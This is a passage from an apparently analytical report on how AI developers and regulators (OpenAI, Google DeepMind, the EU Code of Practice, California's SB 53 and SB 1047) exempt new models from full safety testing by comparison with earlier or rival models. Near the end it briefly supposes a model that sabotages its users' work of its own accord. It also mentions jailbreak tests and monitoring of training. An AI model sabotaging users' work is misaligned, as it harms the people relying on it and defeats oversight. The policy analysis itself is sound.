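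OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. Under it, every model in scope goes through the automated tests before deployment. Legal definitions determine that scope, so a model is not exempt merely because it resembles an older one.

### How a classification passes to the next model

OpenAI released GPT-5.1, an update to GPT-5, in November 2025. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the Preparedness Framework in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the new models as High in biology and chemistry and kept the corresponding safeguards. For cybersecurity and self-improvement, it evaluated near-final checkpoints (versions saved late in training) and concluded that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High.

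OpenAI was right to handle the two classifications differently. Wrongly carrying over a High rating adds safeguards that the new model does not need, but wrongly carrying over a rating below High may lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model without safeguards it does need. The company ran new evaluations to support carrying over the lower rating, though it did not publish the scores in the addendum.

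The biology rating that OpenAI carried over from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 was a weaker basis for comparison than it appears, because it was not a measured level of capability. OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating also did not establish how close GPT-5.1 was to Critical, which OpenAI did not discuss in the addendum.

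OpenAI said much more about how the models behave. In the same document, it reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor at handling harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, although the new model's risk classification stayed the same.

Developers were testing one version of a model and releasing another before GPT-5.1. In January 2025, OpenAI red-teamed a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and used it in two persuasion tests with human participants. The released version had the same base model with small post-training improvements. OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations from this work still held, and ran all the other evaluations on the final model. Anthropic divided its testing of Opus 4.1 between versions in much the same way.

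A checkpoint is about as close to the released model as a reference can be, but the two may still differ. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to assess a nearby checkpoint in depth and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. It considers these techniques not yet reliable, and says developers therefore estimate conservatively how much a model might change between checkpoints.

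By 2026 OpenAI was also using one system card for several products. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covered the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. Later that month OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The dots show why OpenAI needs its clause about conditions of use. Comparing underlying capability would show no difference between the dots and Astra, which OpenAI had already assessed, but an agent that runs all day can do things that a chatbot waiting for questions can't.

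OpenAI also uses comparison with an earlier model to add requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI introduced this requirement in August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol presumably means GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor to which OpenAI compares Astra. A new model must therefore be monitored even if it is only as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In the same post, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework because upcoming models called for a broader approach.

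### GPT-4.1: a release without a system card

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework the next day.

Whether GPT-4.1 was much more capable than earlier models depends on which one it is compared with. OpenAI marketed it as an improvement on GPT-4o, and the gain over that model was large. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). OpenAI also reported gains of 10.5 points on a test of following instructions and 6.7 points on a test of understanding long videos.

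GPT-4.1 was unremarkable compared with OpenAI's best models. Unlike models such as o3-mini, it does not produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, which puts it at a disadvantage on hard problems. The research group Epoch AI found that it solved 5.5% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while o3-mini solved 11%.

OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 posed no new catastrophic risk. Two days after launching it, the company released the stronger reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, with the first system card under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the framework's three areas. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 at the relevant tasks, it was below High too. But OpenAI did not publish this comparison, and it released GPT-4.1 before the public had seen the assessment of o3.

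Critics objected more to the missing information than to the release itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* quotes his complaint that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from its earlier commitment to test them. He thought it was better to remove a commitment openly than to keep it without following it.

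SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in more than 1,000 simulated cases. Its researchers set up a chatbot as a financial adviser, with eleven security rules in its instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The researchers got better results when they rewrote the instructions from scratch according to OpenAI's advice, but this took four to five hours.

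This test measured how well GPT-4.1 kept to a customer's rules. It doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and the Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms of that kind. But system cards usually report on everyday safety too, so by not publishing one, OpenAI also withheld results that its customers could have used. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the SplxAI researchers, thought this made little sense because GPT-4.1 was advertised as a successor to GPT-4o and he expected many businesses to switch to it.

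When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI defended the release by citing two documents. One was the new framework, published a day after the release, with its condition that a model must have a plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold. The other was a 2023 statement that limited its commitments to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". That frontier includes rivals' models, so a company that has fallen behind could release a model much more capable than its last one and still be exempt.

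In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its technical paper for GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours, as Fortune (2025) reported. Although OpenAI had published a paper for GPT-4.5, two months later it explained the lack of one for GPT-4.1 by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release. Because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, the promise leaves open whether it would publish findings for a model like GPT-4.1.

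In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for its models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for refusing harmful requests and 0.96 for resisting human-written jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), but only 0.23 on an academic set of jailbreaks. These figures partly answered SplxAI's concerns. eWeek lists no scores for biology, cyberattacks or self-improvement, the areas in which OpenAI had treated the model as exempt. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism in April with a sentence or two giving the results of the automated tests or the comparison with o3.

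### Google DeepMind's interval and its Flash models

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses a qualitative rule. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it assesses a frontier model before the model's first external release, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A later version is thus compared with the earlier version of the same model, and Google DeepMind decides what counts as material.

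Benchmark scores can miss new capabilities. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a model that gains a new kind of input or output useful for laboratory work may need a thorough assessment even if it scores below the most capable models on general tests. But the Forum thinks a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) may need no extra testing if it doesn't expand what an attacker could achieve.

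In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The sixfold margin was looser than Anthropic's fourfold one, but the three-month limit would normally have come first. If effective compute grows 12x a year, as Anthropic's estimates imply, a sixfold increase takes almost nine months.

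If progress had suddenly sped up, a sixfold interval would have used up a 6x safety buffer, like Anthropic's original one, and left no room for gains from post-training. A developer with a sixfold interval therefore needs a larger buffer or alarms that go off earlier.

Google DeepMind dropped its fixed testing interval in 2025, a year before Anthropic did. The Frontier Model Forum still says many developers may use fixed triggers, under which a set performance gain or period of time leads to a more comprehensive assessment, however far the model seems to be from any threshold. These triggers are meant to catch sudden jumps in capability that benchmarks have missed. A rule that applies only when the developer notices a material improvement protects less well against such jumps.

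In the model cards for its Flash models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper to run, Google DeepMind relies on safety results for a larger Pro model from the same family. The company assesses the Pro model for dangerous capabilities, finds that the Flash model is less capable, and infers that the Flash model can't have reached a threshold that the Pro model did not reach. In the terms used earlier, this is an exemption with k = 1. The reference model has had its own assessment, so exemptions don't build on one another.

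The Forum thinks a comparison with an assessed model is usually enough for models below the frontier, but it warns that two models may perform alike on general tests while one is better in a narrow area relevant to risk. The judgment that a smaller model is less capable is therefore the step most likely to be wrong. Small models can beat larger related models at particular tasks, especially if they are newer. GPT-4.1 mini, which cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.1, did better than the full model on competition mathematics in Epoch AI's tests, and both did better than the larger GPT-4.5. A developer that wants to rely on a related model's results should compare the two models on biology and hacking tasks rather than rely on their average scores.

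Outsiders can check the inference only if the developer has published the larger model's results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it had still not published a model card by 9 April, according to Fortune (2025). Critics said this broke a pledge that Google and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing frontier. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 fell outside such a pledge, but Google could not argue this for a model it called its most capable yet. Until the card was published, a smaller model that relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's results would have had no public evidence behind it.

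The table sets out the rules of both companies under the five parts of an exemption.

| Part | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | The model that OpenAI updated or distilled, by implication | The model as last evaluated | The earlier version of the same model |
| Measure | None specified | Effective compute | None specified |
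| Margin | Any gain short of an "unexpectedly significant" one | Sixfold | Any gain that is not material, without meaningful new capabilities |
| Time limit | None | Three months of fine-tuning progress | No fixed interval |
| Duties waived | Automated tests and review by the Safety Advisory Group | Evaluation until the next round | A further risk assessment |

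## European and American rules on models similar to ones already assessed

Regulators, like the companies, face the question of how different a new model must be to require a new assessment. The European Union has a written exemption, with conditions on the reference model, the test scores and the safeguards. California requires a public report on every new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but lets each developer decide what counts as substantial.

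### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter must assess each model before selling it in the EU and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

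An appendix to the chapter lightens these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a new model can qualify for one risk but not another. Every provider has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

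A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has completed the Code's full assessment, the provider has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out needs none of this.
- The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and about what its tools and setting allow it to do.
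- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Providers can treat the second condition as met for their own models. They can treat it as met for another company's model only if they have all the information they would need to assess that model fully, including its parameters. This rules out most comparisons with a rival's closed model, because few companies would give their parameters to a competitor.

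The allowance for older models lets a provider rely on a reference model that nobody has assessed to the Code's standard. This matters less each year, because a new model must be about as capable as its reference or weaker. An unassessed model from early 2025 can only justify exempting models at that level, and by late 2026 those are mostly small, cheap ones.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

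- After looking for possible risks, the provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, its scores are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

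The rule on benchmarks is close to the k = 1 rule described earlier. It applies to every relevant score, so a provider can't offset a gain in virology with a loss in chemistry. But a provider may disregard minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "minor", and a provider cannot rely on the small size of a gain alone. It has to argue that the gain makes no real difference to, say, someone trying to make a weapon.

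Providers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model. The less certain the measurement, the further below the reference a new model should score. Anthropic's old 4x margin worked the other way, by allowing a new model to exceed the reference.

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released about four weeks after the Code came out, shows how hard the benchmark condition can be to apply. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so it could have served as the reference. Opus 4.1 scored lower on the virology task, as the condition requires, but solved two more of the 35 hacking exercises than Opus 4. A model that solves about half of 35 exercises can easily gain or lose three by chance (the standard deviation is √(35 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3). The difference is therefore within the margin of error, but a margin of three exercises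 in 35 is hardly negligible. Anthropic would have needed a larger test, or an argument that solving two more exercises did not materially increase the risk of cyberattacks.

The condition about other differences covers what benchmarks miss. A provider might give the new model tools that the reference model lacked, remove a filter, or use an architecture whose reasoning people can no longer read. The Code also lists release strategy, the level of human oversight and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. A model can therefore fail the condition because of how the provider releases it, even if its scores match the reference model's. But only known differences count, so a provider that does not look for them can meet the condition more easily.

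### Whether an exempt model can become a reference

Suppose a provider assesses model A in full and then releases model B as similarly safe to A. The Code doesn't directly address whether the provider can later compare model C with B, and its text supports two readings.

On the permissive reading, Model B has arguably completed everything the Code requires, because the rule that excuses it from outside testing is part of the assessment rules. B still goes through the Code's four steps of identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they are not. The AI Office still receives a report on it.

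The stricter reading is based on the rule for when a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is dangerous. The provider must then, within six months, find another reference model or complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. That wording makes sense only if an exempt model has not completed the full assessment, and a model that has not completed it cannot be a safe reference model.

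The stricter reading is better because it fits the text more closely and because signatories are to interpret the Code's provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On this reading, the provider has to compare C with A, the fixed reference, so any minor increase it disregarded in B counts when it considers C. On the permissive reading, the provider could disregard a new minor increase at every step.

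The six-month rule also lets a provider keep selling a model for half a year after the evidence for its safety has failed. Other provisions shorten this gap in serious cases. If a serious incident involving a similar model materially undermines the provider's case for a model's safety, the provider has to reassess that model within a reasonable time. The Code's definition of a similar model includes both safe references and the models that rely on them.

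### The duties that the clause waives

The Code names four duties that a provider can skip or reduce.

| Duty | Usual rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, if the provider can find any | None for the risks where the model qualifies |
| Outside testing after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the strongest version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | None for the risks where the model qualifies |
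| Regular updates to the AI Office | A new report at least every six months on each of the provider's most capable models | None, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk that the provider identified |
| Public summaries | Summaries of the model's report and of the provider's safety framework, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | No summary of the model's report, and none of the framework if all the provider's models qualify |

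All other requirements still apply. The provider must still identify the model's risks, write scenarios for them, run its own evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must keep running lighter tests during development and after release, monitor how people use the model, and report serious incidents. It must also maintain safeguards against misuse and, unless the model is weaker than one that anybody can download, security against theft. By the time the model goes on sale, the provider must send the AI Office a report on it, including its justification for claiming that the model is similarly safe. It must keep documentation available for ten years.

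The provider's own evaluations are the largest item on this list, and no provision excuses a similar model from them. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Read literally, the clause saves a provider much less work than Anthropic's version 2 policy did, because under that policy an exempt model needed no further testing.

People who have worked closely with the Code describe a bigger reduction in work. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), a talk given about six weeks after the Code was published. He gave the example of a company that trains Claude's three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, he said, it will have "very few specific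 things to do" for them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets the clause similarly in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. Under the template, a developer with a similar model may reduce outside evaluation and monitoring for the risks concerned, simplify its reports, and run lighter evaluations that only confirm the model stays within established limits. It must still fully assess any risk for which the model does not qualify, watch for unexpected capabilities, and revisit its decision if new information emerges. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

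This broader reading has some support. The Code's introduction calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk and says companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. The six-month rule also mentions "reduced" parts of an assessment, which suggests that the drafters expected reductions beyond dropping outside testers. But the operative text lets a provider reuse parts of "the model's previous" assessments, which most naturally means earlier assessments of the same model. A company that replaced its own evaluation of Haiku with a few benchmarks would be relying on the spirit of the Code to depart from a fairly clear requirement.

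### A large model and two smaller ones

Suppose a company trains three models, Large, Medium and Small, and puts the same safeguards on each. It assesses Large in full. The scores below are invented and have a measurement error of one point.

| Benchmark | Large | Medium | Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 62 | 55 | 40 |
| Hacking | 48 | 53 | 30 |
| Autonomous work | 45 | 41 | 22 |
| Persuasion | 58 | 52 | 41 |

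Small scores below Large on every test. If the company finds no other relevant difference, Small qualifies for the exemption for all four risks. The company can then release Small without outside testers, a public summary or six-monthly updates, but it must still do its own evaluation of Small and send the AI Office a report.

Medium scores five points higher than Large at hacking, perhaps because the company trained it on more code. It qualifies for the other three risks, but the company has to find outside testers to assess the cyberattack risk before and after release. Since Medium does not qualify for every risk, the company must also provide updates on it every six months if it is among the company's most capable models. The Code does not specify whether a model that qualifies for three of the four risks needs a public summary, so publishing one would be safer.

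Large becomes a safe reference model only when the AI Office has received its report, which matters if the company wants to release all three models on the same day. A company acting in good faith may deliver this report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim version. The Code leaves open whether the interim version is enough to make Large a reference model. If it is not, the company cannot use Large as the reference for Medium and Small until the full report arrives.

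If the company lets anyone download Small, it loses control over the model's safeguards and use. The company could reasonably foresee that this would increase the risk, so Small may no longer qualify.

Finally, suppose investigators find that Large has helped hackers far more than its assessment predicted, and Large loses its status as a reference for cyberattacks. Small then needs a new reference within six months. Medium is a candidate because it went through the whole process for cyberattacks, including outside testing, and still scores higher than Small. Medium could not replace Large as a reference for biology, because the case for its own safety in that area depends on Large.

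### Upgrades, and OpenAI's version of the EU rule

A provider can also treat an upgrade as a new version of a model already on sale. The Code's glossary counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model but sets no point at which an upgrade becomes a new model. A different capability-delta rule applies to versions. If further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use will materially change what a model can do, the provider must complete a full assessment and update the model's report before releasing the change.

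A smaller change does not trigger this duty. But if the model is among the provider's most capable, the six-monthly update must be based on a full assessment. The provider can skip the update on grounds of similarity to the old version only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have not changed since the last report. A series of small upgrades can therefore go without a full assessment for about six months. The provider can also skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, but that model needs its own assessment.

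The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May invokes the similarly-safe-or-safer clause by name, as a reason not to update a model's report. It is looser than the Code in several places:

- The Code requires a six-monthly update unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI will skip the update if capabilities "have not materially changed", and does not mention tendencies or affordances.
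- To skip an update on grounds of similarity, the Code requires a model to qualify for each risk. OpenAI's text leaves out this detail.
- Under the Code, signatories "will" run lighter tests at set points during a model's life. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them.

The word "materially" gives OpenAI a margin that the Code does not. This margin is limited because OpenAI measures change from the last update, so small changes since then still add up to a material one. Outsiders can check only the published framework, which is a summary, so the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter.

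The effect of such differences depends on how the AI Office enforces the Code. Campos expected it to enforce the Code gradually and to concentrate on some areas before others. In August 2025, he roughly guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. He named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and noted that Meta had not signed. The AI Act still binds Meta. Campos could imagine a fine of 3% or 4% of global revenue for a company that resisted, but he thought the Office would prefer not to go that far.

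### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

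The capability comparison matters only for modified versions. A new frontier model needs a report even if it is weaker than the developer's last one. If the law had been in force in April 2025 and had covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI could not have avoided a report by arguing that the model was behind the frontier. But the law has no rule for telling a new model from a modified version of an old one. If Anthropic had presented Opus 4.1 as a modified version of Opus 4, it would have needed a report only if the modification was substantial.

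SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer is then legally required to follow its framework, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it does not. The developer can change its definition at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

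The developer's framework also determines what the report contains. The law requires a summary of the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but does not prescribe particular tests. If the framework excuses a model from new tests because it resembles an earlier model, a short report explaining this may satisfy the law. The public would still learn that the developer relied on an exemption.

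OpenAI's framework never defines "substantially modified". The closest passage describes lighter tests that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. These tests help OpenAI decide whether to update the model's report, which it uses in both Europe and California. This gives OpenAI a rough procedure, but no standard that an outsider could apply to a particular upgrade. The framework gives examples of material changes, such as further post-training, only in a passage limited to models under the EU's AI Act. It is doubtful that this amounts to the explanation that SB 53 requires.

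Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, so the policy's phrase "significantly more capable" is not Anthropic's legal test for a substantial modification. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card if the model was "substantially modified", but it does not explain the phrase in its summary of the proposal.

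An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of a company's own policy. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied this and, according to Fortune (2026), said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The same problem could arise over the phrase "substantially modified". If a framework is vague, the developer can supply its own interpretation after a release, and the law protects reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance.

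### Which models the California law covers

All of this applies only to frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's corresponding threshold is 10^25, though Campos reported that some of the Code's chairs had publicly suggested raising it to 10^26.

California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. The developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into small steps, however "substantial" is defined.

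The total counts raw compute, though, so it misses gains from better methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably cross it soon. It noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models.

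An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to a State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with an annual report in which the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The first report is due in 2027.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, regardless of the models' capability. This duty can cover a model that is never released to the public and so needs no transparency report.

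New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, the act places obligations only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports matter for exemptions because they can reveal that a model was more dangerous than its similarity to an older one suggested.

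### The comparison clause in SB 1047

California considered a more explicit exemption in 2024, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill was broader than SB 53 and would have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, as well as on developers. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to review developers' annual certifications and publish summaries of its findings. The governor vetoed a later version.

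Under the bill's early text, a model could be exempt because it was weaker than another exempt model, which might itself have been exempted by comparison. A developer could therefore compare model B with A, then C with B, then D with C. Capability could not rise along this chain, because the text allowed no margin by which a new model could exceed the one it was compared with.

If "weaker" means a lower score on every relevant test, no later model in a chain of exemptions can score as high as the first on any of those tests. The first model, A, must have been exempt for some other reason, such as evidence that it lacked dangerous abilities. B is exempt only if it scores lower than A on every test, and C is exempt by comparison with B only if it scores lower than B on every test, so C also scores lower than A. The same reasoning applies to D and every later model.

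If a rule exempts models slightly more capable than a reference model, and each exempted model can become the next reference, the capability allowed without full assessment could rise with every new model. SB 1047 could permit a moving reference without this risk because it allowed no increase in capability. The EU Code disregards minor increases, so its fixed reference matters more.

The argument depends on using the same tests at every step. Suppose model A scores 50 in both biology and hacking. A developer compares model B with A in biology alone, where B scores 45, and overlooks that B scores 60 in hacking. It then compares model C with B in hacking alone, where C scores 55, and overlooks that C scores 70 in biology. In each comparison the newer model seems weaker, but C scores higher than A in both subjects.

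A developer could get a similar result by using several reference models at once. If one exempt model is good at biology and another at hacking, a new model might match the first in biology and the second in hacking, and be more dangerous than either because an attacker could combine the two skills. To prevent this, a rule must require the new model to be weaker than the same reference model on every test. The EU Code's glossary does this by defining "model" in such comparisons as a single model version.

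Measurement error also weakens the ceiling. If testers treat scores within one point as equal and compare each new model only with the one before it, the tenth model could score ten points above A even though every model passed. Comparing every model directly with A would limit the excess to one point.

Models can also change after the comparison. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists several kinds of "post-training modification", including fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Any of these could raise B above A after B was exempted. If a developer then compared C with the modified B, C could exceed A too. The ceiling holds only if a modified model loses its exemption until someone compares it again.

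## Arguments that a model adds nothing to what rivals have released

The EU Code makes it hard for a company to use a rival's closed model as a reference, but several companies' own policies let a developer argue that its new model adds little risk because a rival has already released something similar. Developers mostly use this argument to justify weaker safeguards or the release of a model they admit is dangerous. They only sometimes use it to decide how much testing a model needs.

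### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Another developer has released a model as capable as ours.
2. Anyone who wanted to misuse our model could use that one instead.
3. Releasing our model therefore adds little risk.

An ordinary exemption relies on an earlier assessment of the reference model. When Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 4.1, for example, it relied on an assessment of Claude Opus 4 and on the safeguards that went with it. A developer that points to a rival's model relies only on that model being on the market. If nobody has properly assessed the rival's model, comparing the two won't show whether both are dangerous.

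*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the argument with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no riskier than the existing state of the art. The baseline for such judgements is stable in most mature safety-critical industries, but each AI developer chooses its own, and that baseline shifts as rivals release new models.

The first premise is hard to verify because a developer knows less about a rival's model than about its own. OpenAI, for example, runs its dangerous-capability tests on versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. It normally can't get such a version of a rival's closed model, so it would have to guess what that model could do for someone who broke through the safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations don't systematically compare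 models with existing alternatives.

The second premise fails if the rival's model is better guarded. Let p be the chance that an attacker gets the help they need from the rival's model, and r the chance that they get it from ours. If the two attempts are independent, our release raises the attacker's overall chance of success by

r × (1 − p)

If both models are well guarded and p and r are each 10%, our release adds 9 percentage points and almost doubles the attacker's chance, from 10% to 19%. If the rival's model has hardly any safeguards and p is 95%, our release adds only half a point. The argument therefore needs a rival's model that is poorly guarded as well as capable. (The increase is smaller than the formula gives if the same trick tends to work on both models.)

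A new model can also add risk by making an attack cheaper. If an attack costs $100,000 with the rival's model and $5,000 with the new one, many people who could not afford it before now can. OpenAI considers cost when it decides which dangers to track, asking whether someone could already cause the harm at that scale and for that cost, not just whether anyone could cause it at all.

A rival can later withdraw its model or improve its safeguards. The new model might then be the easiest one to misuse, even though it added little risk at release.

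Finally, the second premise concerns only misuse. If a model might sabotage its users' work of its own accord, a similar model at another company does not make it safer. Each company that deploys such a model creates another opportunity for sabotage.

The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. A developer can test such a model thoroughly, attackers can strip out its safeguards, and the rival can't recall the copies. The argument is much weaker when a company justifies an open-weight release by pointing to closed models, because a closed model may be protected by filters and account checks that an open one lacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would still base precautions on how an open model compares with the closed frontier. It calls for the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring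 if the model exceeds that frontier, and for simplified evaluation and self-governance if it is well below. As the frontier advances, a model that can help build a weapon may come to count as "well below" it. The framework also cautions that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm an open model could do later.

### What the companies' policies allow

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case of a rival that releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

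- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

The provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It does not excuse OpenAI from testing, but the third condition gives limited protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 21% and still meet this condition. If other companies had the same rule, each could weaken its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, and a still less careful newcomer would let them go lower. The first condition has to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. The framework doesn't say whether OpenAI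 would restore its old safeguards if the rival fixed its model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also take rivals into account when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because one of the things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not say that the three conditions apply to this judgement.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' models an ordinary factor in decisions about misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are publicly available and have few safeguards. The framework also lets Google use weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's rule is stricter because it requires OpenAI to do better than the rival. Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for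 judging safeguards against misalignment. This is sensible, because a misaligned model can do harm of its own even if rivals' models are also misaligned.

Meta has moved away from a threshold that allowed this argument. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could say that its own did not do so uniquely. Under version 2, now called Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to such an attack, even if other models could too. Part of the definition of the critical level, one step above high, still uses "uniquely enable".

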